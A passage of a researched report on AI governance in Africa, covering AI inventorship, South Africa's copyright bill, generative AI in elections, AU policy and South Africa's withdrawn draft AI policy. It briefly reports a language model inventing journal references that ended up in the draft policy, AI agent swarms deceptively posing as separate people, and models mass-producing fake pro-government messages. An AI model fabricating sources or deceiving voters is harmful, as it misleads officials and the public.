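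South Africa's patent office checks whether an application meets the formal requirements, but not whether the invention is new or inventive. According to Adams & Adams' *AI as Inventor Article*, a treaty and the office's earlier directives also appear to have barred the registrar from demanding evidence of who the inventor was or how Thaler had acquired the right to apply. The application was formally in order, so the registrar had to accept it. The grant is therefore weak evidence that South African law recognises AI inventors.

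Thaldar and Naidoo defend the result anyway. The Patents Act does not define "inventor", and they think its purpose of promoting innovation supports including AI. They relied partly on an Australian judgment in Thaler's favour, which a higher court later overturned. Mupangavanhu (2025), in *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law*, reads the Act as recognising only human inventors but argues that the rules need rethinking. Hlomani and Rens do not discuss DABUS. The patent would not settle their question about copyright, because copyright arises under a different statute and without an application.

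### The Copyright Amendment Bill in late 2026

Parliament first passed the bill in 2019. The president sent it back in 2020 because he doubted that it was constitutional. When Parliament returned a revised version in 2024, he referred it to the Constitutional Court. The court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026) sets out its ruling of 26 June 2026. The judges upheld section 12A, finding its fair use standard clear enough and its limits on owners' rights justified. They also upheld most of the other exceptions, including those for libraries and for making computer programs work together. But a majority struck down five subsections on copying for education.

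According to *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026), the court's majority preferred fair use to a closed list because fair use can adapt to new developments, which is also Hlomani and Rens's argument for it. But the majority rejected the education provisions partly because they would have let institutions copy whole textbooks, damaging the publishers' market. Publishers could object to commercial AI training on similar grounds, since it also copies whole works. The ruling does not stop anyone from challenging the exceptions once they are in force.

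The bill is still not law. SAMRO (2026), which represents music rights holders, pointed out in July that the ruling left the existing copyright rules unchanged and that Parliament had to fix the rejected provisions first. Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that in October the trade minister was still waiting for the bill to take effect before South Africa could join a treaty on books for blind readers. For now, the 1978 Act still applies to AI developers and artists in South Africa, including its closed list of exceptions and its 1992 rule on computer-generated works.

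## AI in elections, African Union rules and outside control of the technology

AI can imitate a politician's face and voice, but Timcke and Hlomani judged in February 2024 that it was "not yet a primary threat" to democratic processes in Africa. They thought it could soon become one if unrestrained. They expected AI to rework existing political structures, not replace them. If they are right, AI will help parties that already pay people to spread rumours do so more cheaply, and help governments that already watch their opponents watch more of them.

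Timcke and Hlomani base their forecast largely on analogy, drawing on political sociology and law and extrapolating from how earlier technologies spread. In Kenya, for example, people say "vitu kwa ground", roughly "things are different on the ground", as a warning that online popularity may not win votes without local organisation. The analogy is weakest on cost, because generative AI can produce persuasive material far more cheaply than the people who ran earlier social media campaigns. Timcke and Hlomani recognise this in *Decoding the Ballot*, where they warn that AI allows large-scale manipulation for little money.

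Many of the report's other findings concern inequality. AI could help officials check voter rolls, but a badly designed system could exclude people who are already marginalised. Suppose an electoral commission uses software to compare the photographs of ten million voters and flag apparent double registrations. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of six million urban voters and 0.5% of four million rural ones, that is 6,000 urban voters and 20,000 rural ones. They will lose their vote unless someone checks each match before deleting a name.

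An outsider could discover the difference in error rates only by testing the software. The report therefore recommends independent oversight of AI in elections and access to algorithms and data for civil society groups. It also recommends that electoral commissions be open with the public over the long term, and that governments update their laws and coordinate them across the continent. The authors think technical audits are not enough and also want researchers to study the political and economic causes of the harm.

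Timcke and Hlomani make the danger sound more immediate in a January 2024 article for the South African newspaper Business Day, where they argue that Africa lacks binding rules on AI in elections. The two positions are compatible, since a threat can justify legislation before it arrives.

### Electoral principles and missing rules

Timcke and Hlomani begin their legal argument with two continental texts. One is a 2002 declaration by African heads of state on the principles of democratic elections, which is soft law. The other is the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, a treaty the AU adopted in 2007. Both commit governments to free and fair elections under impartial electoral bodies, but they predate generative AI. National data protection laws add some enforcement, because a regulator can act against a party that misuses voters' personal data. Timcke and Hlomani conclude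 that Africa has the principles it needs but no binding rules that apply them to AI.

They propose a continental amendment on AI in elections. They also want transparency about AI in political messaging, limits on microtargeting, audits for bias, and oversight by electoral bodies or data protection authorities.

Microtargeting means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. A party might buy a list of phone numbers, match them to social media accounts, and promise land to rural tenants while assuring commercial farmers that it will protect their property. Neither group sees the other's message, so journalists and rival parties may never notice the contradiction. Generative AI saves the party the work of writing hundreds of versions. Timcke, writing alone in Research ICT Africa's *Africa, AI and the need to go beyond token democracy* (2024),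 also points out that AI's opacity makes this manipulation hard to detect.

The proposed measures would address different abuses. A data protection authority could investigate how the party got the phone numbers, and a public archive of political adverts would let reporters compare the two promises. Neither would help much against a fake video sent to everyone, which requires no data about voters. A duty to label AI content would cover the video, but only if someone could identify who made it. None of these measures would work well against a paid supporter who posts in a private WhatsApp group as an ordinary citizen.

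Governments could add AI to the 2002 declaration fairly quickly, but only an amendment to the Charter would bind the states that ratified it. Governments that intend to misuse AI have the least reason to ratify one. The Charter took five years to enter into force, and allAfrica reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Republic of the Congo had still not ratified it as they prepared for elections.

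Ratification doesn't guarantee enforcement. Under the Charter, the AU Commission monitors elections, reports on them to the AU's political bodies and can call out abuses. *African elections*, the Institute for Security Studies' analysis of the AU's response to the 2025 polls, finds that the AU prioritises procedure over political competition and democratic substance. If the AU is reluctant to criticise uncompetitive elections, it is unlikely to act over an unlabelled AI-generated video.

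So far, new guidance has mainly been soft law. In *New frontiers of information manipulation hit voter choice*, Timcke and Hendrickse (2025) welcome guidelines on digital and social media in elections that Africa's electoral authorities developed through their association. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, has also addressed elections in the digital age in Resolution 655.

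Timcke and Hlomani's proposed overseers have weaknesses. According to *Electoral Management Bodies, Digital Technologies, and the Future of Elections in Africa*, researchers have found that electoral bodies lack adequate independence, which has damaged public trust in them. Governance researchers point out in Creamer Media's *AI can make African elections more efficient but trust must be built* (2024) that many also lack data science skills and infrastructure. A commission that used AI to clean its own voter roll would also have to audit itself. A data protection authority would avoid that conflict, but its powers usually cover only personal data, and its budget may depend on a government seeking re-election. Access for civil society is one of the more useful recommendations in *Decoding the Ballot* because it does not rely entirely on either regulator.

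### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

South Africa held a general election in May 2024, three months after Timcke and Hlomani made their forecast. In *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024) tried to establish how much AI had influenced the election, using indirect indicators: the spread of AI-generated disinformation, foreign manipulation, and changes in trust in government and the media.

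They identified few cases of AI-generated disinformation and concluded that it did not appear to have had a significant impact. Trust in the news media fell from 61% in 2022 to 57% in 2024, still well above the global average of 40%, and they found no notable decline linked to AI. But national trust scores are a crude measure because they can't show whether a particular fake misled voters in a particular place, and a four-point fall could have many causes.

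Fact-checkers had a similar impression. In Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), they recall preparing for a large number of fake videos of President Cyril Ramaphosa. The impersonations they did find were often poor, but people still engaged with them.

The best-known fake was a 30-second video in which Donald Trump seemed to endorse former president Jacob Zuma's uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party. The news agency AFP found that it was an altered 2017 NBC interview, according to CIPESA's *Disinformation and Electoral Integrity in South Africa’s 2024 Polls*. DW cites a study that found it was the most-shared AI content of the election. A well-known account shared it on X. The Institute for Security Studies' *Disinformation, governance and the South African election* discusses the role of Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, whom investigators had already identified as the main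 amplifier of an earlier online campaign.

MK's most serious attack on the election did not depend on AI. Van Damme and colleagues describe how party members stormed the electoral commission's storage facilities on 26 May and posted pictures of blank ballot boxes, implying without evidence that someone was stealing votes. The researchers also found paid influencers who promoted one party and attacked another, then swapped sides in a later campaign. This fits the forecast well, because existing political networks did most of the damage and AI only gave them some extra material.

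Even if AI fakes were rare overall, they could have mattered in politically active WhatsApp groups. Van Damme and colleagues mapped political discussion on X, but WhatsApp is far more popular in South Africa. In *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) analysed 22,384 messages by 6,283 users in 47 such groups and found that AI-generated deepfakes helped false stories spread. The disinformation relied on fear in 41% of cases, on identity in 32% and on imitating credible journalism in 27%. These percentages do not measure how much of the material came from AI, and politically active groups are not typical of the country.

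Researchers who count only deceptive fakes may also miss much of what campaigns do with AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) confirms that deceptive use in the 2024 elections worldwide was more limited than researchers had expected. But its fieldwork in Taiwan and India found uses of generative AI that journalists and fact-checkers had not anticipated.

There is less evidence about AI's benefits for elections. The Press Council's *Digital authoritarianism a growing concern*, which summarises CIPESA's findings on the 2024 elections, reports that few African countries had used AI to run or observe elections, and that those few had used it on a small scale, with some positive results. Acheampong, who studies digital elections at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, warns that without transparency such systems may simply provide new tools of manipulation. Timcke takes a similar view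 in Research ICT Africa's *Focus on the democratic fundamentals* (2025), arguing that political and institutional reform should come before AI tools.

By October 2026, researchers were studying a more advanced threat, malicious AI swarms. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep up separate identities, coordinate, and adapt to people's reactions with little human direction. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They consider mixed operations more likely for now, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts while AI writes and translates the messages.

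Two conditions particular to Africa limit this threat, but neither is a reliable defence. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and radio remains the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, who can spread a false story to people offline. AI models also perform worse in many African languages, which makes convincing propaganda harder to produce but also makes automated moderation and fact-checking less effective.

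Timcke and Hlomani's judgement that AI was not yet a primary threat has held up fairly well, at least in the elections researchers have examined. There seems to be no comparable study yet of South Africa's 2026 local elections.

### Foreign suppliers and African governments

Timcke and Hlomani argue that the danger depends heavily on who controls AI. They say foreign companies and governments largely shape it in Africa, often with little regard for African needs, while public debate assumes that African societies are free to decide how to use it. Foreign-owned platforms influence which political news people see by ranking the posts in their news feeds. Foreign suppliers also market mass surveillance systems to African states. Timcke and Hlomani say facial recognition was already helping to suppress opponents and activists in Uganda, and might soon do so in Zimbabwe.

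ETTG (2024) similarly describes the United States and China competing for influence by investing in Africa's digital infrastructure, and warns that dependence on them could limit African control over AI. However, it cites Timcke's work for this point, so it is not fully independent support.

Timcke and Hlomani want "African democrats" to bring AI products under democratic control while the technology is new and the rules are still unsettled. They use this term for people in government, civil society and industry who defend voting rights, self-determination and human rights. *Decoding the Ballot* adds that African states should coordinate their own regulation while taking part in international AI governance. In his 2024 piece, which Hlomani did not co-write, Timcke also suggests a global minimum corporate tax to counter the power of large technology firms, and making African elections less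 winner-take-all so that parties have less to gain from cheating.

The emphasis on outsiders can obscure how much African governments decide for themselves. Ugandan authorities chose to use facial recognition on the opposition, whoever supplied the technology. CIPESA's *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report*, which covers 14 countries, finds that governments are deploying AI surveillance that violates privacy and discourages free expression. In Rwanda, pro-government propagandists used language models to mass-produce social media messages that looked like public support.

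Uganda's 2021 election complicates the argument about outside control. Schroeder and colleagues recount that Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. A foreign company had restrained a government, however imperfectly, and more national control would have removed that restraint. Timcke and Hlomani want democratic control, which differs from control by whoever governs. But many of their remedies need governments to pass laws and fund regulators, which the governments most in need of restraint are least likely to do.

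### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Continental AI Strategy was still a draft when Timcke and Hlomani discussed it in Business Day. It is unclear which draft they meant, because the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies' *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* is a separate text that is also presented as a continental strategy. The AU Commission released the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) for validation in May 2024, and ministers adopted the final version in Accra that July. Hlomani does not appear to have commented publicly on the final strategy or on the South African draft policy of 2026.

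The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers several of the concerns Timcke and Hlomani raised. It lists disinformation that manipulates political systems among the risks of AI, and makes information integrity and media literacy one of its fifteen action areas. One of its aims is a larger African role in global AI governance. Member states are to write national strategies and develop regulations for advanced AI systems. The strategy is soft law, so it cannot provide the binding rules that the pair called for. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI, so enforcement would remain much as Timcke and Hlomani described it.

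The strategy required the AU Commission to prepare a five-year implementation plan. ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* reports that the AU is using this plan to help members draw up harmonised national strategies. Progress toward enforceable rules looks slower. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) analysed 99 AU documents and found mostly broad digital policies and communiqués, with overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI. In 2025, CIPESA found no AI-specific legislation in any of the 14 countries it studied.

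A national AI policy also does not guarantee restraint. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists Rwanda, along with Egypt, Mauritius and Zambia, among the few African countries that have adopted one, yet CIPESA found the synthetic pro-government messages in Rwanda.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. According to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework*, the 86-page document proposed a state-backed insurance fund for people harmed by biased or faulty AI, modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department as calling the policy "a work-in-progress"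 that would need extensive consultation.

News24 then found that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, after an internal inquiry confirmed that it cited fictitious sources. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations, meaning a language model had invented them.

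The false references left readers unable to tell which proposals had evidence behind them, though they do not show that the insurance fund or any other proposal was a bad idea. The episode supports Timcke and Hlomani's case for outside scrutiny. The department and the Cabinet had both approved the document, but journalists found the problem within about two weeks because the text was public. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an algorithm that sorts a voter roll unless the electoral commission gave them access to it.

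Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and the formal notice followed on 12 June. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that in September Malatsi promised a new draft by March. By the end of October the timetable looked less certain. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public will not see the text until Cabinet approves it for comment, which will not happen before March 2027. Any law based on the policy would take longer.
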